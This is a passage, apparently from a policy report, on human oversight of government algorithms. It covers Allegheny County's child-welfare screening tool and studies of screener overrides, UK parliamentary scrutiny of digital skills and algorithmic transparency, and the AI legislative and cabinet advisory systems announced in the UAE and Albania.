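Pennsylvania counties must investigate every report of what state law defines as child abuse. They can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect and other risks, which make up about four fifths of the total in Allegheny County. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and runs the scoring tool. The tool uses records of earlier child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and births to estimate how likely a judge is to order each child removed from home within two years. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with 20 covering the 5% of children at the highest estimated risk. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

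Under the rules in place in April 2024 (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. Only a supervisor can override that, and must give a written reason. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the software preselects closing the report. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and no recommendation. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

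Removal from home is an official decision, so the tool might be predicting the authorities' behavior more than the danger to a child. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), whose team built the tool, tested this against hospital records in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The odds of hospital treatment for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so a high score was a weaker sign of physical danger for Black children.

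### How the county has revised it

Version 1 combined two models. One predicted whether the child would be removed from home, and the other whether somebody would report the child again. The screener saw the higher score. The second model often gave high scores to children whose parents were fighting over custody and kept calling the hotline. Version 2 replaced Version 1 at the end of 2018 and predicted only removal. The developers also added birth records and the allegation as inputs. They dropped public benefits records and most of the behavioural health data because the source systems had changed and no longer matched the training data.

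The county adjusted the model again in January 2019, and version 3 was in use by July. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls it the most recent version. The rules for using the score have changed separately. In 2019 the software recommended closing a report only if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, which applied to 4% of reports. By 2024 the score limit was 12 and the minimum age was 7, so the recommendation covered more families. The county's leaders made such changes, with advice from staff and analysts.

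The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026. WESA (2023), Pittsburgh's public radio station, reported that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged people to file formal complaints about it. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The suit names only people as defendants, but NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, expects the tool to feature in the case.

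### What staff did when the scores were wrong

Officials can rely on a model too much or too little. Automation bias can lead them to act on a false alarm or overlook a problem the model missed. Algorithm aversion leads them to ignore a useful model after seeing it make mistakes. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to justify decisions to others reduces it.

A fault in version 1 let researchers look for automation bias in real cases. From August 2016 to December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool gave some families a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners saw and did. They studied 11,802 reports on which staff had a free choice. Most of the scoring errors were small.

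Screeners' decisions matched the correct score, which they had never seen, more closely than the one on the screen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. Investigators, who didn't see the score, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

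Staff did less well with false alarms. At the time, the software labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory" to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label, and 57% of those that shouldn't have had it. They overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general, but still investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports. Some of those investigations may have been reasonable, since a family just below the cut-off can also need a visit.

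De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why staff caught so many errors. Screeners could still open the underlying records, which were correct even when the tool misread them, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff may be less likely to resist a wrong score. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had made decisions without the tool.

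The overrides protected some families, but the fault lasted about 16 months. Version 1 stayed in use for 27 months, so the county corrected the fault in time by the measure used for other cases here, though mainly because the version lasted so long. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

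### How staff changed racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that it would have referred every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation, and compared those outcomes with staff's actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018. They also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an extended analysis.

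| Investigated, in the repeated analysis | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The original gaps were 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it, so the main result held. In the interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information unavailable to the tool. But the gap was almost the same in the period before the tool.

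Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compare decisions from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's introduction, and find that the gap between reports involving Black and white children fell by 3.3 points from 10.9. Among high-risk reports it fell by 6 points, which they attribute largely to the preselected investigation. The overall gap shrank sharply at first and then partly returned. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The county commissioned *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, which estimates that the gap shrank by 32%, but that estimate wasn't statistically significant.

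These findings are compatible because staff can make the tool's decisions less unequal even as it makes their own more consistent. Neither finding shows that the remaining gap is fair, since that depends on how often children in each group are actually in danger.

### Why human oversight often fails

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Requiring human oversight then gives false reassurance, so agencies adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. Agencies and their suppliers can also avoid blame when something goes wrong. The EU AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers is open to the same objection.

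Green would put more of the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would review both before adoption.

Poland is a common example of the weakness he describes. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Overriding a computer takes effort and can lead a manager to ask questions. Even in Allegheny County, some screeners told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it.

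Recent studies of child welfare staff show a pattern different from automation bias. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and left out the context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. This isn't necessarily good oversight, since the staff may have been ignoring useful warnings.

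The field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) suggests that a score can help even when staff can disregard it. Workers in a Colorado county could see a score for some randomly chosen reports. When they had the score, they investigated low-risk Black and white children at more similar rates. Black children made up only about 4% of those in contact with that county's system, but they appear in half of all reports in Pittsburgh, so the result may not carry over. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also found fewer hospital admissions for child injuries, perhaps because workers with the score could concentrate on other details of the allegation.

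Green's criticism applies most strongly to policies that merely name a human decision-maker. The Allegheny screeners had independent records, experience and permission to disagree, and they still let most of the wrong "mandatory" labels stand. An agency that wants to rely on overrides should therefore measure whether they improve decisions.

### A rule for single cases

Suppose an official must choose yes or no and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Whenever she and the tool disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which she is right. If she overrides the tool in N such cases, the change in the number of correct decisions is

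N × q − N × (1 − q) = N × (2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is above one half. If an official disagrees with the score in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, overriding it every time yields 20 more correct decisions than following it. If the official is right in only 40, overriding yields 20 fewer.

A screener's overall accuracy doesn't settle whether she should override the tool's score in a particular case. In an invented example with 1,000 reports, the tool alone would judge 800 correctly and the screener alone would judge 700 correctly. They disagree on 300. In 60 of these, the caller has told the screener something that isn't in the records, such as that a violent partner moved out last week.

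| Disagreements | Cases | Screener right | Tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows something the tool doesn't | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Both rely on the same records | 240 | 52 | 188 |

She gets 800 decisions right if she never overrides the tool, 700 if she always does, and 836 if she overrides only in the 60 cases where she has private information. The last result is better than either she or the tool could achieve alone. A sensible rule is therefore to override when she can name a relevant fact that the tool lacks or has wrong, and otherwise to be wary of her own disagreement, including a general feeling that the score is too high.

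How sure a screener should be before overriding the tool depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as in the formula for Amsterdam's threshold. If missing a danger is four times as bad as investigating needlessly, she should be more than 80% sure there is no danger before closing a report that the tool recommends investigating. To investigate a family that the tool doesn't flag, she needs to be only 20% sure there is danger. Allegheny County's rules have the same asymmetry, since a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one.

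### Why an override rate proves little

In a second hypothetical office with the same tool and the same 300 disagreements, the screener overrides the tool in 60 of them at random. She is right in about 20 and wrong in 40, so 780 decisions are correct. Both offices override 6% of reports, but the first gains 36 correct decisions and the second loses 20. Poland's low override rate would have been harmless if the profiles had almost always been right. It is worrying mainly because staff had little time or encouragement to check them.

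The override rate also depends on how researchers count. For version 1 of the Allegheny tool, De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff overrode 34% of "mandatory" labels, while Cheng and colleagues put the rate at 21%. The first figure is based on reports and the scores shown on screen, and the second is based on children and corrected scores.

Estimating q is harder because it requires knowing who was right. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again. On that measure, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but 2 points less accurate with cleaner data from the county. If the tool and staff disagreed about 40% of the children, staff were right in less than half of disagreements in the first data set (about 44%) and more than half in the second (between 52% and 53%). Stapleton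 and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

A county could get a better answer by investigating a random sample of the high-risk reports that supervisors had decided to close. If 340 out of 400 such families needed no help, q would be 85%, above the 80% bar. But those 340 families would face an investigation that a supervisor had already judged unnecessary, so the sample should be no larger than it has to be.

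### Four powers to overrule a system

Overriding the score in one case does not change the system for the next family. Officials may also need to change a threshold, return to an earlier version or stop using the system, and these decisions affect far more people. The division below is one way to give each power to people with the information and authority to use it.

| Power | Who should hold it | What should trigger it |
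|---|---|---|
| Override one case | Screener or supervisor, with a written reason | A relevant fact that the tool lacks, or a wrong input |
| Change a threshold | Elected council, on the department's advice | A new law, a change in the cost of mistakes, or sampled overrides that show the cut-off is wrong |
| Return to an earlier version | Senior official responsible for the system, with technical staff | An update that fails its tests or changes results for a group unexpectedly |
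| Suspend the system | A named duty official or an outside auditor, each able to act alone | A serious fault of unknown extent, or an input that may be unlawful |

Many overrides can add up to a change of policy. If supervisors cancelled every flag at a score of 18, the threshold in practice would be 19, although no council had voted for it. Managers should look for patterns in the written reasons. If staff keep citing the same missing fact, the developers may be able to add it as an input. If staff keep finding that the score leaves out a family's history, somebody should check the database before approving more overrides. Such a review might have exposed the false zeros before December 2017.

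Going back to an earlier version after a bad update works only if the old model still suits the current data. Version 1 in Allegheny County used benefit records that had since changed, so restoring it in 2019 would have brought back the mismatch between the model and its data. An agency can reduce this risk by running the old version in the background for a few months after each update, without showing its scores to staff, and checking that its inputs still arrive correctly.

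Suspension should be easy to order, because the person who spots a serious fault may not yet know how many families it affects. Restarting the tool should require a published explanation, then approval from someone who doesn't run it. A court or council can end a tool's use altogether, but will usually be too slow in an emergency.

Suspending the tool also carries risks, because screeners make mistakes without it. According to Allegheny County DHS, before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison relies on the tool's own measure of risk, so it probably favors the tool. Partial suspension may sometimes be enough. For example, the county could have switched off the "mandatory" label and let staff decide from the records while it repaired the database.

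### When an update makes experience misleading

Screeners in Allegheny County often had to guess when to distrust the tool, because they didn't know which data it used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly different details to see how the score changed.

An update can make a screener's reliable rule for overriding the score unreliable. Suppose a screener working with version 1 had learned to discount high scores in custody disputes, and was right in 70 of 100 such cases. Her overrides led to 40 more correct decisions than following the score would have. Version 2 no longer predicted repeat calls, so a high score in a custody dispute became more likely to reflect a real risk of removal. If she kept discounting those scores and was now right in only 30 of 100 cases, she would make 40 fewer correct decisions than if she had followed the score. She could not tell from the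 scale that anything had changed, since it still ran from 1 to 20.

Updates can also remove the advantage a screener has from information the tool lacks. Version 1 did not use the allegation, so a screener who had just heard a serious one had information that was missing from the score. Version 2 included the allegation, so a screener who kept adjusting the score for it would have counted it twice.

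The county gave version 2 a new display to signal that the model had changed, but staff can't learn from a new design which habits to drop. A more useful notice would list the facts that the new version uses for the first time and show past cases where the two versions' scores differ sharply. Supervisors could also sample more overrides in the first months after an update, since earlier estimates of q apply to a version no longer in use. Staff can't easily check their own overrides. Before the tool arrived, screeners didn't learn what happened to the families they had assessed, and in 2024 the county was still only planning to give them tailored feedback on their overrides.

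## The United Kingdom and the skills needed to govern models

Rules about updates and overrides depend on people understanding what they approve. The United Kingdom is a good place to check whether officials have that understanding, because several parliamentary committees have recently examined the government's digital staff, contracts and records. Many of their figures come from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament.

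### Staff, money and old systems

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state*, published on 3 June 2026, covers digital government in general, but AI models depend on the same staff, data and suppliers. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology and employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals. The MPs concluded that it still needs more of the right people and should value their skills more at senior levels.

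Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a summary of the committee's report, adds that contractors account for 40% of staff costs and earn three times as much as civil servants, which implies that they make up less than a fifth of the staff. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's Incubator for AI, told the MPs that digital expertise in government was "far below industry" and that the people in charge of technical delivery had often been the director general of something else. Reliance on contractors is a particular problem when a model changes every few months, because the person who knows why the team changed a threshold may have left before an auditor asks.

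Old computer systems make models harder to monitor, because staff need consistent, dated records to compare one version of a model with the next. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) gives an official estimate that 28% of central government systems were "legacy" in 2024, a term that includes systems the supplier no longer supports or nobody can update. Of the 72 highest-risk systems, 21 had no funding for repairs.

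The science committee also criticised the public sector's dependence on a few large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays even on poor terms. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* describes a ten-year, £472 million contract that the tax authority awarded in March 2026 to AWS, the only bidder. A department that can't credibly threaten to leave has little leverage if its supplier won't announce model updates or allow an audit.

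On 22 October, 20 weeks after its report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the main points of the government's reply in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

| What the committee wanted | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Annual figures on digital spending | Existing financial systems can't produce them |
| A strategy to end lock-in | Agreed |
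| Use of a 2027 break clause in Palantir's NHS data contract | Neither agreed nor ruled out |
| Better coordination on old systems | Agreed, with an action plan for a taskforce by the end of 2026 |
| The names of bodies without basic data protection practices | Declined |
| A Government Chief Digital Officer at the highest civil service rank | No direct answer |

The missing spending figures weaken one of Parliament's main powers, because members have to know what a model costs before they can attach conditions to its funding.

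### Vacancies and pay

Around half of the roles the civil service advertised in its digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, according to the Public Accounts Committee. Technical architects, who design how systems fit together, faced a 35% pay gap with the private sector, or about £30,000 a year. In a National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 70% said difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. The committee had raised the shortage in earlier reports and doubted that the latest reforms would succeed where others had failed.

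In July 2026 the committee received a progress report from Emran Mian, then the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Mian (2026) repeated the aim of raising digital, data and cyber staff from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030, but acknowledged that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. The target is also a weak measure of the capacity for oversight, because it counts staff who build websites the same as staff who can test a model. Mian's other indicators include staff retention and course completion, but not whether a department can detect a faulty update.

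Responsibility is divided too. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises an earlier letter in which Mian explained that the Government Digital Service sets standards and runs central programmes but doesn't control departments' hiring or pay. A week after his July letter, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the new prime minister was merging DSIT with the business department, which left it unclear where in government the digital service would belong.

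### The transparency standard

The UK's nearest equivalent to the Dutch algorithm register is a collection of records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* lists the standard as mandatory for all departments and for arm's-length bodies (agencies that operate at some distance from ministers) that serve the public.

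Departments were slow to comply. The Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. According to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, written when there were 59 records, teams didn't submit them immediately despite ministers' backing because they first had to search through large amounts of information. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

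The government's *Working in the open* page states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. That statement does not cover arm's-length bodies or any tool a department introduced or discovered after March. Without a total for the tools that need a record, nobody can turn the count of 136 into a compliance rate. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to this standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

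Departments can also withhold details. In a case before the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Department for Work and Pensions cited guidance that departments generally don't have to publish anything exempt under freedom of information or data protection law. A department may well use these exemptions for fraud-detection models, which can do benefit claimants the most harm.

### Unclear law and weak remedies

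Even a skilled official may lack the information or legal power to control a model. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to find the risks. People may not know that AI affected a decision about them, so they can't seek a remedy.

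Regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, according to a press release from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reprinted by Wired-Gov as *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee wants an AI law and a single oversight body. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, this body would approve high-risk uses in advance, withdraw unsafe systems and order remedies for individuals without prohibitive costs.

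Not everyone thinks new powers are the main need. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". At a hearing in February 2026, regulators called for more funding and closer cooperation. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A new body would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that such a body might know too little about individual sectors, and that any law should allow for regular updates to AI systems. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

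### What each role has to be able to do

Course certificates are weak evidence of whether somebody can oversee a changing model. A department could instead set each person a practical task, such as those suggested below, and repeat it after any material change to the model.

| Role | Skill | Task that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | State the objective and the acceptable errors | Write on one page how many people the model may wrongly flag for each problem it finds, and defend the number to MPs |
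| Senior official | Own changes and stopping rules | In an unannounced drill, suspend the model within an hour and keep payments going without it |
| Buyer | Secure rights to audit and exit | Use the contract to get an auditor into the supplier's system, then move a copy of the data and logs to another supplier |
| Caseworker | Judge single outputs | Review 20 old cases, five with a planted error, and name the fact that justifies each override |
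| Auditor | Test versions | Run 1,000 old cases through two versions and find the group whose results a colleague has secretly changed |
| Committee | Know what to request | Turn a two-line notice of retraining into a request that an overall accuracy figure can't satisfy |

The minister doesn't need to know how to program for this task. Officials can present the options, as in the table of thresholds for Amsterdam, but if the minister can't say how many needless investigations are acceptable, the officials end up making that decision.

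Digital purchasing skills are especially scarce. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* reports that a new central team for digital purchasing will have 24 experts, or one for every 250 of the government's roughly 6,000 mostly general commercial staff. A trial exit from a supplier is expensive, but it could reveal before an emergency that, for example, the supplier keeps the logs in a format nobody else can read.

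A caseworker who overrides the model in all 20 cases will catch all five planted errors but wrongly depart from the model in the other 15, so examiners should count both missed errors and wrong overrides. Examiners also need to give her the records and time she would have at work. Better training wouldn't help a caseworker who lacks access to the case file. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the human rights committee's view that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the output properly.

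*The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) shows that auditors at the National Audit Office are also still learning. The office expects a small number of AI case studies in 2026–27, consistent methods for priority work by 2029, and routine checks of AI across its audits only between 2030 and 2035. A model retrained every quarter from 2026 would go through at least 12 more versions before 2030.

### A committee session on a retrained benefits model

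Suppose a benefits department uses a model to choose which claims to check before payment, and retrains it every April and October. A Commons committee holds a session on the April version in mid-July. The department handles 200,000 claims a quarter, 40,000 of them from disabled people.

| | January–March, old version | April–June, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags that found a problem | 4,000 | 4,500 |
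| Disabled claimants wrongly flagged | 1,200 (3.0%) | 2,000 (5.0%) |
| Other claimants wrongly flagged | 4,800 (3.0%) | 3,500 (2.2%) |

The committee won't see this table unless it asks for the figures by group. Two or three weeks before the session, its staff should request:

- the change log, with the date, reason and approving official for each new version or threshold
- the number of people flagged, rightly and wrongly, in each group before and after the change
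- the results of running the same old claims through both versions
- the error limits the minister approved and the rule for suspending the model
- the contract terms on updates, audits and exit
- the results of random checks on claims that the model didn't flag

Five questions would then cover most of what the members need to know.

| Question | Answer that should cause alarm |
|---|---|
| Which version is in use today, and who approved it? | "The supplier manages updates." |
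| Whose results changed, and in which groups? | "Overall accuracy improved." |
| How many wrong flags are acceptable, and who decided? | "That depends on how many reviewers we have." |
| What would make you suspend the model, and who could do it tonight? | "The situation hasn't arisen." |
| How does a claimant learn that the model selected her, and how can she challenge it? | "An official always makes the final decision." |

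In this example, the official could truthfully answer the question about groups by saying that the model has improved. The share of flags that find a problem rose from 40% to 45%, and wrong flags fell by 500. But 800 more disabled people faced a needless check, while 1,300 fewer non-disabled people did. The official might add that the model doesn't use disability as an input. The model could still treat disabled people differently, because other inputs can stand in for disability, as they probably did for nationality in the Dutch model.

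The retraining may not have caused the shift, since the claims could have changed between the two quarters. Members should therefore look at the test that ran the January–March claims through both versions. If the new version flags many more disabled people among those same claims, the retraining caused the shift. The test can't show how many of the extra flags are wrong, because nobody investigated those claims at the time. The department would have to check a sample of them to find out.

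Only the minister can properly say whether a 5% rate for disabled claimants is acceptable. If she never set a limit, that is itself a finding. A department that can't answer any of the five questions can't tell whether its model is good.

The timing of the committee's questions matters as much as their content. Governments normally have two months to reply to a committee's report, so even if the committee reported on the day of the session, a punctual reply would arrive in mid-September, about two weeks before the next retraining. A reply that took 20 weeks, as the one to the science committee did, would arrive in early December, after the version it described had gone out of use. The committee should ask for the missing figures in writing within two weeks, and for the same figures again after the October update.

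### Ways to close the skills gap

Of the efforts to build these skills, training reaches the most people. A government certification programme attracted 10,000 learners in its first three months and awarded 1,132 certificates, according to Beyond the Vote. The Public Accounts Committee also wants clearer digital skills for the civil service's 290,000 operational staff, who include those dealing directly with the public (Wired-Gov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025)). But the programme's figures measure attendance and completion, and Mian describes some of its training as vendor-led. Suppliers have more interest in teaching people how to use their products than when to switch them off.

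Parliament can employ its own specialists. It already has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs members on research, and committees can appoint advisers. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at Birmingham, advised the human rights committee. The Public Accounts Committee has stronger support because it works from NAO reports, and the survey of 87 bodies gave it figures that no department had volunteered. This suggests that permanent staff with access to government data help more than an adviser hired for one inquiry. Permanent staff could also keep a file on each important model from one parliament to the next. But politicians can close such an office by cutting off its funding, as the US Congress did to its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

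Secondments bring in current knowledge faster than recruitment. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that they wanted more secondments, including "tours of duty" from the private sector. Gilbert told the science committee that younger people with a dream would accept lower pay if the salary was still reasonable. The committees give no evidence that secondments improve oversight. Somebody who stays for a year sees only two versions of a model retrained every six months, and a secondee from a supplier may later return to the company whose contract they helped supervise.

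Outside auditors can test a system without relying on its operator's account. When the Dutch Court of Audit checked nine algorithms, only three passed. Auditors hired by the department they are auditing may be lenient because they want to be hired again, so it would be safer for Parliament or a regulator to choose them. Auditors also need access to the system, which the buyer has to secure in the contract.

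AI tools could help a small committee staff compare long documents or search change logs, as proposed for Congress. The British government's Incubator for AI has already built a tool that analyses responses to public consultations. The NAO plans to use AI throughout its work, including Microsoft's Copilot, so its auditors could end up relying on Microsoft while examining a department's dependence on the company. But such tools can only search the records that departments supply, and suppliers may update the tools too.

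Permanent specialists would probably help the committee in the example most, because its main difficulty is knowing what to request. Caseworkers need training and access to records, and the department needs testing that it doesn't control.

The main objection to all these remedies is that expertise changes little without powers. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, said of select committees: "They shine a light; they don't drive change." The science committee knew exactly which spending figures it wanted and still didn't get them. Beyond the Vote reports that in May 2026 DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee most deadlines for its AI recommendations had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later.

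Powers can also go unused because nobody has the knowledge to use them. Commons committees can send for people, papers and records, but a member who doesn't know that a change log exists won't ask for it. Persistence can also help. The Public Accounts Committee was still pressing DSIT about skills nearly 15 months after its report, and the number of records rose from 33 to 136 after the committee criticised the transparency standard.

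Parliament could combine expertise with legal power by passing an act that requires the department to send the committee a comparison of a model's old and new versions within two weeks of every material change. If no comparison arrived, the department would have to go back to the old version, provided it still worked. The committee would need staff who could understand the comparison, but it would no longer depend on the department's willingness to reply.

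## AI at cabinet level in the United Arab Emirates and Albania

British committees struggle to find out how departments use AI, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania have publicised their use of it and placed it near the top of government. The UAE is building a system to track the effects of laws and propose amendments, and its cabinet already has an AI adviser. Albania made a chatbot called Diella a minister in September 2025. Neither government has shown that everything it has announced works.

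### What the UAE has announced and what is running

The UAE cabinet approved an AI-based legislative system in April 2025. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes a database that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would use this database to track how laws affect people and the economy each day, and would regularly suggest updates to the laws. The government expects lawmaking to become up to 70% faster. In the Financial Times article *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025), AI researchers said that the plan went further than anything seen elsewhere, but that details were scant.

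The system was still in development in November 2026. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government aimed to make it available to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The cabinet's AI adviser is further along. *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that ministers began using it on 2 September. Its 32 AI assistants analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and follow up on decisions. The adviser also considers national priorities and earlier cabinet decisions, and gives a final recommendation on each subject, according to *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (The National, 2026). This could create a feedback loop, because some of those earlier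 decisions will have followed its own recommendations. Outsiders can't easily check for such a loop, because the system's rules keep cabinet business confidential.

It is unclear how the adviser relates to the "National Artificial Intelligence System". That system was to become an advisory member of the cabinet and all federal boards in January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The September meeting also approved a system for issuing decisions with support from agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. The announcement didn't explain whether a minister must approve each decision. Al Hammadi said in November that oversight and decision-making would remain with humans, according to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026).

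Other UAE projects concern everyday administration. The first AI agents, for work such as tax audits and procurement, date from May 2026, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026). WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that on 25 November the cabinet approved a shared platform for such agents and set a date for Mira, an assistant for the public.

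| System | Announced function | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE legislative system | Track the effects of laws and draft amendments | In development, due in 2027 |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Analyse proposals and recommend decisions | In use since September, with no public record of its advice |
| UAE administrative agents | Help with tax audits, procurement and support | First agents introduced in May |
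| Mira | Help people use government services | Due in March 2027 |
| Diella as an online assistant | Help Albanians obtain documents | In service since 2025 |
| Diella as a minister | Manage and award public tenders | No known award |

### From data to enacted law

In January 2026 the UAE cabinet's secretariat, with the Abu Dhabi company Presight and the consultancy PwC, published a white paper on the legislative system. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) summarises the paper's central idea, a "digital twin" of the country's law. This live copy would monitor how laws work, propose amendments and simulate their effects. People would make the decision at every critical point.

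Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* describes later steps in which AI would help draft new legislation within limits that people set. Officials would then monitor the law against chosen measures and issue guidance or make "local adjustments". Before a draft reaches the cabinet, a ministerial council for AI and development reviews it and makes a recommendation, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*.

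Suppose small shops must renew their licences every year and 20% renew late. The system proposes a two-year licence.

| Stage | What happens | Can elected members refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The system reports the late renewals | No |
| Draft | AI drafts an amendment and specialists review it | No |
| Ministerial council | Ministers review the draft and advise the cabinet | No |
| Cabinet | Ministers approve the bill, possibly with AI advice | No |
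| Federal National Council | Members debate the bill and may amend or reject it | Yes, but the country's rulers can overrule them |
| Ratification | The rulers approve the law and the president issues it | No |
| Adjustment | Officials monitor the effects and change details | Not if the executive can make the change alone |

The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the Federal National Council's 40 members, and an electoral college of citizens chosen by the emirates elects the other half. Under Article 110 of the constitution, the president can issue a law that the council has rejected twice, provided the rulers ratify it. The president and cabinet can also issue urgent decree-laws while the rulers' own council isn't in session, and the Federal National Council is only notified afterwards. The country's main data protection law, from 2021, is a decree-law.

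The UAE can therefore show whether continuous amendment works technically, but not whether a parliament could control it. In a country where parliament has the final say, members could block the two-year licence when the bill reached them, but they would have less control over the adjustments that followed. Parliament could let officials correct a form or a deadline but require a vote on any change to who qualifies, much as agencies could review a model again only when it changes materially.

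### What faster lawmaking would cost

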